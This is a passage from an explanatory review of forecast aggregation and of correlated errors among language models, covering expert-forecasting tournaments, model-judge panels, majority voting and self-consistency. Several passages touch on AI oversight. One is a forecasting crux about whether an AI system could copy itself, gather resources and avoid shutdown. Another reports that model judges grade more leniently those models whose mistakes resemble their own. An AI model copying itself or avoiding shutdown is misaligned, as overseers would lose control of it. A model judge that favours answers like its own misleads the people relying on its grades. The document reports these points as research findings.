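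Combining the two groups' forecasts wouldn't have fixed either miss. For hydrogen, the experts were $4.00 too low and the superforecasters $3.00 too low, so their average of $4.00 was $3.50 too low. When two forecasts err in the same direction, the error of their average is halfway between their errors, so averaging them can't beat the better one.

Across all the questions with known answers, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual participants beat a sample of the educated public but didn't beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it didn't beat the trend rule.

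So after four months of discussion, participants' forecasts still differed enough that combining them helped. Testing whether the discussion itself helped would require comparing the final median with the median of the private forecasts from the first stage.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so readers can't use the short-term results to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to adopt. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether artificial general intelligence will exist by then. The experts gave that a 9 percent chance, and the superforecasters gave it 1 percent.

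### Looking for the source of a disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned group were all domain experts.

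*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a discussion between people concerned about AI risk and sceptics. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other. The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the result doesn't show how a typical panel would respond to discussion.

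Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the answer to one of the best cruxes would be expected to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

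Part of the difficulty is that the answer to a crux can move both sides' estimates in the same direction. Suppose a concerned expert thinks a yes is 50 percent likely and would raise their estimate of the risk to 30 percent, while a no would lower it to 10 percent, for an average of 20 percent. A sceptic thinks a yes is 10 percent likely and would raise their estimate to 1 percent, while a no would lower it to 0.02 percent, for an average of about 0.12 percent. A no would halve the gap between them to about 10 points, but a yes would widen it to 29 points, even though the sceptic's estimate would rise about eightfold.

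The groups agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon serious harm might come and what form it would take, which an average of their forecasts for 2100 would not have shown.

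### Talking openly, then answering privately

Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol, which combines open discussion with private answers. The name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first research a question and answer it alone. They then see one another's anonymous answers, and a facilitator helps them discuss the evidence and what the question means. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second answer, and the organisers average these without requiring the group to agree.

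Discussion is especially useful when a question is ambiguous. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Two think a checked proof is enough and answer 60 percent, and three think the Clay Mathematics Institute must recognise it and answer 5 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is 27 percent, but neither number measures the panel's view of AI, because the experts answered different questions. If they discuss their answers, they can discover the misunderstanding and then answer the same question. If they see only the median, the first two may move towards 5 percent for no good reason.

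In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol with 76 participants, randomly assigned to eight groups. The participants estimated 14 future events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, and the researchers later compared these estimates with what happened. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the feedback and discussion improved both individual and group judgments. Because the outcomes were in the near future, the test provides little evidence about how well discussion works for questions that nobody can check for decades.

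IDEA protects the independence of judgments less than Delphi does, because a confident or senior person can sway the discussion and people still remember what they heard when they give their second answers. Giving those answers privately does let people disagree without having to defend themselves again. Keeping the first answers also lets organisers see how far the discussion moved the group, and eventually whether it moved the group in the right direction.

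### When disagreement is the result

The American researcher Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi in 1970 for questions about what to do. Organisers choose participants who represent opposing positions. Participants suggest options and rate how desirable and feasible they are. The feedback then focuses on the points that divide the panel, and in the next round the organisers ask for the strongest arguments on each side. A Policy Delphi succeeds if it gives a decision-maker a good account of the alternatives, even if the participants are as divided as they were at the start.

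This would suit some of the questions that Saeri and colleagues asked. They consider disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI largely factual, since better evidence could resolve it, whereas disagreement about who is responsible is largely about values. For example, people's views on how liability should work partly determine whether they would hold a company that rents out computing power responsible for what its customers' AI agents do. Averaging can cancel errors about a fact, but a purely moral disagreement may have no measurable true value for the average to approach. An average rating of 3 out of 5 could then be a compromise that hardly anyone on the panel supports.

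## Why separately built models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, even when they answer without seeing one another's replies. Answering separately rules out the herding that the Delphi method was designed to prevent, and engineers often combine such models in the hope that each will make different mistakes. If the models then read each other's answers, they may also conform to one another.

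### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards, which test many models on the same multiple-choice questions. Stanford's leaderboard, HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. The leaderboard of the AI company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

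When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Almost every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

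More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. According to a regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. The figure rose to about 74 percent if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

These shared errors can decide a vote. Suppose two of five models give the right answer. If the other three each choose a different wrong option, the right answer wins with two votes. If all three choose the same wrong option, the right answer loses three to two.

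However, random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option on each HELM question attracts three-quarters of all errors, and the other two attract an eighth each. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong answer 59 percent of the time when both were wrong, almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues found. Whether this agreement would count as a shared weakness depends on why the option is tempting.

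### Adjusting for accuracy

Two models that are usually right will usually agree, so a measure of shared mistakes has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

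A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of the questions and would give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or 1.3 percent. The expected agreement is 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 75 percent, the score is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.28.

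The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just the most likely one. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, divided into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions.

Because the score is calculated from probabilities, it also depends on how confident the models are. Take two identical models that are right on 80 percent of four-option questions. Their score is 1 if they are always certain of their answers, but only 0.21 if they give 70 percent probability to the answer they choose and 10 percent to each other option. Models could therefore look more similar as they become more confident, even if their answers stay the same. This probably doesn't explain the whole trend, since Goel and colleagues saw it with other measures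 too, and Kim and colleagues found a similar one by counting answers alone.

Shared mistakes also distort grading, because a model judge tends to mark a mistake correct if it would have made the same one. Goel and colleagues had nine model judges grade answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a more accurate Llama model's.

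### Answers that can't be wrong

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests that had no single correct answer, based on real conversations, and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They scored how similar two responses were using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models most often answered that time is a river.

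Two responses to the same request are bound to be somewhat alike. Jiang and colleagues report that responses to unrelated requests have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, but they offer this only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using responses that answered the same request but expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of their similarity.

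Schaeffer and colleagues also found that responses about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Neither group collected people's answers to the same requests. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who did compare models with people on creative tasks and found that models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do.

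These results matter to someone who asks several models for ideas, but they don't show how often the models make the same mistake, because a river metaphor isn't an error even when many models produce it.

### A correlation of 0.77 between forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77 across the three pairs. Spiro concluded that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise". Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference to the correlations.

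The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two sets of forecasts have the same variance and are unrelated to each other and to what happens. Their errors still have a correlation of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{outcome})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{forecast})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{outcome})}$$

If half the answers are yes, the variance of the outcome is 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, their variance is 0.0625, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.3125, or 0.80. Random number generators with that spread would therefore have more correlated errors than the three models did.

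The models did better than random numbers, with mean squared errors of 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. They may well share biases too, but the figure of 0.77 can't show that they do.

The correlation of 0.77 does correctly show how little averaging the three would help, since it makes their effective number of judgments 1.18. But some of the error they share was unavoidable. If an event had a 30 percent chance and then happened, everyone who correctly said 30 percent was 70 points too low, and averaging their forecasts doesn't change that.

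Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human crowds, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. A fair comparison would require individual people to forecast the same questions as the models, with the same information, and would use the same formula for their errors. The Metaculus community forecast can't replace these individual forecasts, because it averages out much of the variation between people. The people and the models should also have similar accuracy and spread, since both affect the correlation. Human errors can also be highly correlated. The economists Diebold and colleagues studied had error correlations of 0.58 to 0.84.

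Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would remove the outcome term, because the outcome is constant within each group. Unrelated forecasts would then have a correlation of zero. The human comparison would still be necessary, because an outcome that surprised everyone would make all the forecasts wrong in the same direction.

Kim and colleagues' third test has a similar weakness. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's error by subtracting a human rating from the model's rating. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65, but part of that could come from quirks in the human rating, which enter every model's error. Their leaderboard results don't have this problem.

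Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community forecast from before the launch with the one from February 2023. The community had moved towards the models' forecasts (correlation 0.20), but the models' forecasts and the community's February forecasts were also both closer to what eventually happened. After Spiro accounted for that, the models' remaining influence was not statistically significant (coefficient 0.023, p = 0.36). With a coefficient of that size, a model forecast ten points above the community's would raise the community forecast by about an extra quarter of a point.

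The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule out a small influence. It also covers only the first few months of ChatGPT, before the three models whose forecasts Spiro used existed, so the people on Metaculus could hardly have copied them. The test can't show whether forecasters who consult today's models pick up their errors.

### Possible causes

Researchers can rarely change one feature of a commercial model while keeping the rest fixed, so most evidence about why models make the same mistakes comes from comparing existing models.

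One reason may be that developers train their models on much of the same public web text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) checks the output of four models from different companies on writing systems against the available data. The models deviated from the data in the same ways, and the paper attributes this to their shared web text. That is plausible, but the models probably also have a similar broad design and similar later training, which could contribute too.

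If models learn their biases from human writing, they should make the same mistakes as people. Spiro compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with that of the Metaculus community before ChatGPT's release and found a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, the models and the community both overestimated the chance of yes by 25 percentage points. But five subject areas are very few, and without technology the correlation falls to 0.55. Both biases are also calculated by subtracting largely the same outcomes from the forecasts, which creates some correlation by itself. After ChatGPT's release the correlation was −0.28, but Spiro could not distinguish the change from chance.

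Among models on Hugging Face, Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture (the basic design of the network) raised agreement on wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by 6.6. Pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40 percent of the time, compared with the 13 percent expected from random choice. A shared architecture or developer therefore explains only a small part of the agreement beyond chance.

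Goel and colleagues studied two Falcon models from one developer, one with the usual transformer architecture and one with the Mamba architecture. They measured how similar each was to other developers' models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests.

| Pair | Similarity before tuning | Similarity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
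| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Before tuning, the two Falcon models were the most similar pair despite their different architectures, so a shared origin seems to matter more than a shared design. After tuning, every pair was more similar, and the Falcon transformer's similarity to the models from other companies rose four- to sevenfold. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers tune their models on similar instructions. Some of the rise could also come from the models becoming more confident, which increases the similarity score even if their answers stay the same.

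The comparison can't separate the effect of preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, from that of other tuning. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who found that models with preference training give less varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly. This doesn't necessarily make two models alike, but it could if both learn to please people in the same way.

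Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs or probabilities, can copy even rare errors directly. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher model had learned to cut some lists short after the seventh item, and did so in 2.25 percent of its answers. Students trained with an objective that pushes them to cover everything the teacher might write made the error in about 1.5 percent of answers. Students trained with an objective that mainly discourages them from writing what the teacher would not made it in none of 6,400 answers. How much distillation contributes to the errors that commercial models share is unknown, because companies disclose little about their training.

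A test's format can create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. This pattern depended on one small Llama model, and only a smaller effect remained without it.

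Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether models that construct text in similar ways also make the same mistakes. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended requests and measured how much better a file-compression program shrinks two models' responses together than separately. They then removed the part that response length and character mix would predict, so that the remainder reflects the order and structure of the text.

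Pairs of models whose text differed more chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, even after Tieman and Markou accounted for accuracy and the meaning of the responses. The average correlation between text difference and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation between pairs. It shrank to −0.106 when they measured meaning another way. Majority votes of five models chosen for their different text gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups.

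The text came from ordinary requests and the errors from exam questions, so the result suggests that some similarities between models persist across very different tasks. Tieman and Markou suspect that these similarities come from shared data, architectures and training methods, and possibly distillation, but they didn't test these causes separately.

### Are the questions just hard?

Two students who study separately will both fail the hardest questions in an exam, but that doesn't mean they think alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that earlier estimates of correlated errors overlooked this effect of question difficulty. They reanalyse the data from the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on.

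Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It models the probability that model j gets question i right as

$$P(\text{right})=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the question is, and a_i is how strongly success on it depends on ability. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Two models have an excess correlation if they succeed and fail together more often than these probabilities predict. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method can also account for tempting wrong answers.

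Assuming that all items were equally easy produced strong excess correlations, much like those Kim and Goel and their colleagues had found. Allowing difficulty to vary removed most of the excess and made some correlations slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues had already done a simpler check on difficulty, sorting questions by how many models answered them correctly. The models were about equally similar at each level, and slightly more similar on the hardest questions. This is some evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but questions that equally many models get right can still differ in how tempting their wrong answers are.

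Both approaches estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide shared errors. Suppose ten models learned the same false claim and therefore all fail a question about it. Either approach will estimate that the question is extremely hard, predict that all ten will fail, and find no excess correlation. If we add ten models that never learned the claim and answer correctly, the question no longer looks extremely hard, and the first ten models' joint failure shows up as excess correlation.

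Jo and colleagues found that whether models seem independent can depend on which other models are analysed with them. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models seemed almost independent, although they probably share much of their design and training. As the researchers added other companies' models, correlations between the OpenAI models appeared. The same happened with 40 very similar statistical models that predicted people's incomes. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions and models can make any pattern of answers look independent.

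The dispute therefore remains open for HELM, where the models may all be too alike for a comparison to show what they share. The evidence for Hugging Face is clearer. Its models formed two clusters that matched developer and model family better than accuracy or strengths in particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the correlation among these models is real.

### Why common failure harms a vote either way

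A majority vote is less accurate when voters make the same mistakes, whether because the question is hard or because they share a blind spot. In the earlier example, the evidence misleads voters on one question in five, but their errors are independent within each type of question, misleading or not. An analysis that adjusts for difficulty would therefore find no excess correlation, even though the majority is right at most about 80 percent of the time, however many voters are added.

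The raw correlation is therefore the one that matters to someone who relies on the vote. It helps explain why nine model judges can be worth only about two independent votes.

The frequency of common failure also depends on how often each model errs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept one is

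$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

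Lowering the correlation between two models' errors can help less than making both models more accurate. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. Adding a less similar model can therefore help less than adding a more similar one if the less similar model makes more mistakes.

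How to prevent shared mistakes depends on their cause. If people or unrelated models can answer the questions a panel gets wrong, the panel's members share a weakness, and replacing some of them may help. If nobody can answer those questions with the evidence available, different models won't help much, and the panel needs better evidence.

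## How much a panel or vote of models adds to a single model

A vote can still correct mistakes that the models don't share. One way to hold a vote is to ask the same model a question many times and take its most common answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. With 40 answers per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

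One way to build a panel is to ask several different models. In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues proposed grading texts with a panel of smaller, varied models, and reported that the panel did better than a single large model judge on six datasets.

### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how much a panel of models adds to a single model. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as the right answer. The models answered separately, and their most common label became the panel's answer.

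The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the effective number of votes

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18$$

The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs. The best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8 percent, so eight more judges added two correct answers per 1,000 pairs. In Kohli's simulation, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The simulated figure is so high partly because independent wrong votes would often split between the two wrong labels.

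All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. When all nine chose the same label, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

Models may make the same errors because some pairs are hard, so Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them, then simulated independent votes within each group. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8 percent of the 22-point gap between the panel and the prediction, or 13.5 percent with ten groups. But people's disagreement may be a poor measure of how hard a pair is for models, in which case this control would miss some of the shared difficulty.

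The answer key probably contributes to the judges' shared errors too. On the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, an average of 35 percent of people had chosen the panel's label, and on 22 of them no label got half the votes. If the key is debatable, all the judges who disagree with it are marked wrong together. This can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

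Kohli also simulated panels of people by drawing ten human labels at random for each pair. These panels were worth 5.8 independent people. On two similar datasets, they were worth 4.0 to 4.8 independent people, while the nine models were worth 2.4 and 2.5 independent models. Because the draws mix labels from many people, they can't show how strongly the errors of ten particular people would correlate. A higher effective number also doesn't mean that people are better at the task, since careless mistakes lower the correlation between their errors.

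*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) shows the difference between independence and quality even more clearly. It compares the scores of two panels of model judges that picked the better response in each of the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average judge | Effective votes | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 63% | 3.75 | 60.3% |
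| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.41 | 93.3% |

The small models had a much higher effective number of votes, but their combined vote was far less accurate, partly because ties counted as wrong. The effective number measures how much a panel reduces its members' errors, not how large those errors were to begin with.

Whether votes are independent matters when someone uses them as evidence. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses, one of which was better according to the reference labels, on samples of 100 pairs with ten votes per pair. A statistical test that treated all 1,000 votes as separate observations found a significant difference in 79 percent of the samples. A test that counted each pair once found a significant difference in only 52 percent. The first test identified the better set but greatly overstated the strength of the evidence. With a smaller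 true difference, the same mistake could make a system that was only lucky look better than its rival.

### Cleverer weighting

Kohli tried several ways of giving some judges less weight to account for overlap among them. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. A standard method that estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone lowered it to 70.7 percent. Weights based on the error correlations raised it to 72.4 percent, but on a dataset with two possible answers they reduced accuracy from 88.7 to 86.2 percent.

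At least one judge chose the right label on 949 of the 1,000 pairs, so a perfect rule for choosing among the judges would have scored 94.9 percent. The weights scored far lower because they were the same for every pair and couldn't give a usually outvoted judge more weight only when it was right.

Removing judges helped slightly more. The panel gained 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely resembled those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Removing any one of six judges improved the vote, but Kohli measured these gains on the same pairs used to identify which judges to remove.

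### Why 32 judges have three different sizes

The effective number of judges also depends on what the panel is meant to estimate. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three sets of questions that 100 people had labelled. Two sets, MNLI and SNLI, contain sentence pairs like those above. In the third, αNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations. The table shows how many judges or people the panel was worth under three measures.

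| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong errors | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Distance from the split in human opinion | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of the judges' deviations | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The right-or-wrong measure uses Kohli's formula and treats every label except the most popular one as equally wrong. The measure based on human opinion compares the panel's vote shares with the shares of people who chose each label. It gives the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would estimate the human shares as well as the panel does.

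Suppose 60 percent of people choose one label, 30 percent another and 10 percent the last. If we ask m random people, the squared error of their vote shares, summed over the labels, averages (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m, or 0.54/m. If all 32 judges on a panel choose the most popular label, the squared error of their shares is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. The panel gets the right answer, but it describes human opinion only about as well as 0.54/0.26, or 2.1, random people would, because its votes show none of the disagreement.

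The variety measure compares the patterns of judges' deviations from human opinion but ignores the size of those deviations. It also treats deviations in opposite directions the same as deviations in the same direction, although only opposite ones cancel. A panel can therefore become more varied and less accurate at the same time. Li and colleagues construct a four-judge example in which variety rises by 14 percent and the squared error of the panel's vote shares rises by 25 percent.

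The right-or-wrong measure is therefore the relevant one for someone who needs a single correct label, and the distance from human opinion is relevant for someone who wants to know how divided people are. More judges of the same kind would hardly help show that division. Li and colleagues estimate that 32 judges already provide 94 to 96 percent of what an unlimited number would.

### Better than the average member, worse than the best

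Verga and colleagues found that panels help, but Kohli found almost no benefit. Kohli explains that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, while he compared his with the best one. On his sentence pairs, the average judge was right 67.5 percent of the time, and the panel beat it by 4.5 points.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent, which beat 11 of the 15 models but fell well short of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

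A vote can also be more accurate than every one of its members. In *SynthAVE*, seven models, each run with three prompts, checked whether product descriptions supported a claimed detail, such as the colour of a laptop stand. The 21 configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority vote was more accurate than any single configuration.

The table also includes five-model panels tested by Tieman and Markou, who used half of the questions to choose the best member and the other half to score it, so luck in the choice did not inflate its score.

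| Panel | Average member | Best member | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges of sentence pairs | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| 15 models on Colombian law | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| 21 configurations on product data | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| Five models, average of ten benchmarks | 65.5% | 84.7% | 78.1% |

Whether a vote beats its best member depends on how far that member is above average, as well as on how much the vote gains over the average. On the product data, the vote scored 7.2 points above the average configuration and beat the best one, which was 4.1 points above average. The vote gained more on Colombian law, 9.7 points, but lost to the best model, which was 15.9 points above average.

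The panel's lead on the product data may be smaller than it looks. *SynthAVE* accepted 88.9 percent of its reference labels without human review because the panel agreed with the data generator's label. On those items the panel was counted as correct, and any judge that disagreed with it was counted as wrong. An expert audit suggests that about 2.4 percent of the accepted labels are mistaken. Correcting them would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93 percent. The best configuration could have matched that only if it had been right on at least about half of the mistaken labels, so the panel was probably still better.

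A vote of several models may not beat its best member, even if their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote of three models differs from the strongest model's answer only when the other two both give the opposite answer. Suppose the strongest is right 90 percent of the time, the others are right 75 percent of the time each, and all errors are independent. The weaker two correct the strongest model's error on 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 5.6 percent, of questions and outvote its right answer on 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.25, also 5.6 percent, so the vote is no more accurate than the strongest model alone. If the weaker two are wrong together on 15 percent of questions instead of 6.25 percent, but their errors are still independent of the strongest model's, the vote's accuracy drops to 83 percent.

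Most real combinations of models seem to do worse than their best member. Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible trio from 20 to 30 models on each of three benchmarks. The vote beat the best member in 9.95 percent of trios on a broad knowledge test, 4.68 percent on a test of common misconceptions and 0.61 percent on questions that require combining facts from several documents. On average, the vote was 2.7 to 7.1 points worse. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that letting one model override another's answers in competition mathematics can improve a weaker model, but has no clear advantage over simply using the more accurate one.

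These comparisons understate the benefit of voting, because people often don't know which model is best until they have the answers. Someone who picked one of the 15 models at random for Colombian law could expect a score of 74.6 percent, and voting would protect them from picking a model that scored 57.7 percent. If they can check some answers, testing the models first may help more than polling them all. A hundred questions will usually show which of two models is better if one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 90 percent. Nobody can run such a test on forecasts that will stay unresolved for decades, so voting is more useful there as protection against choosing a bad model.

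### Choosing the members

A panel made up of the models that tested as most accurate can improve when weaker models replace one or two of them. Li and colleagues started with the best five or seven of their 32 judges on each of four datasets and tried replacing one or two. In all eight cases they found a panel with 25 to 56 percent more variety and accuracy 0.1 to 1.1 points higher. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Removing a strong judge did little harm because the strong judges overlapped so much.

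The gains in accuracy need confirmation on new questions. In each case, Li and colleagues compared either 3,645 or 6,475 candidate panels and scored the winner on the same 1,000 items they had used to choose it. A gain of 0.1 points is one item, which could easily be luck. The gain for seven judges on SNLI is more convincing because two-thirds of the candidates beat the original panel.

When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and the vote's accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone did better, at 93.3 percent. On a second dataset, where the leading models were barely more accurate than the small ones, the mixed panel's vote was the most accurate of all the panels tested.

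Using different models generally improves accuracy more than using different prompts. On the product data, three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8 percent, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9 percent. Both panels cost roughly the same to run because each requires three answers per question.

### What repeated answers can fix

Self-consistency means asking the same model the same question many times and taking a vote among its answers. As the number of answers grows, the vote settles on the one the model gives most often. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and two wrong ones 30 percent each, the vote will almost always be right once there are enough answers. If it instead gives one wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong.

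*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting over 64 answers made small models less accurate on most problems in a hard science test. This doesn't necessarily lower the overall score. Suppose a model is right 20 percent of the time on six questions, where it gives one particular wrong answer more often, and 70 percent of the time on four others. If it answers each question once, it gets four of the ten right on average. With enough votes, it gets all six of the first group wrong and all four of the second group right, so its expected score is unchanged.

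Longer reasoning may make a model's wrong answers more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match when the mode was on, so agreement between a model's answers was a less reliable sign that they were right. Weighting answers by the model's confidence didn't help. None of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model clearly beat a plain majority vote. When Kohli asked the nine judges in his panel to reason step by step, the correlation between different models' errors also rose, from 0.391 to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2 percent.

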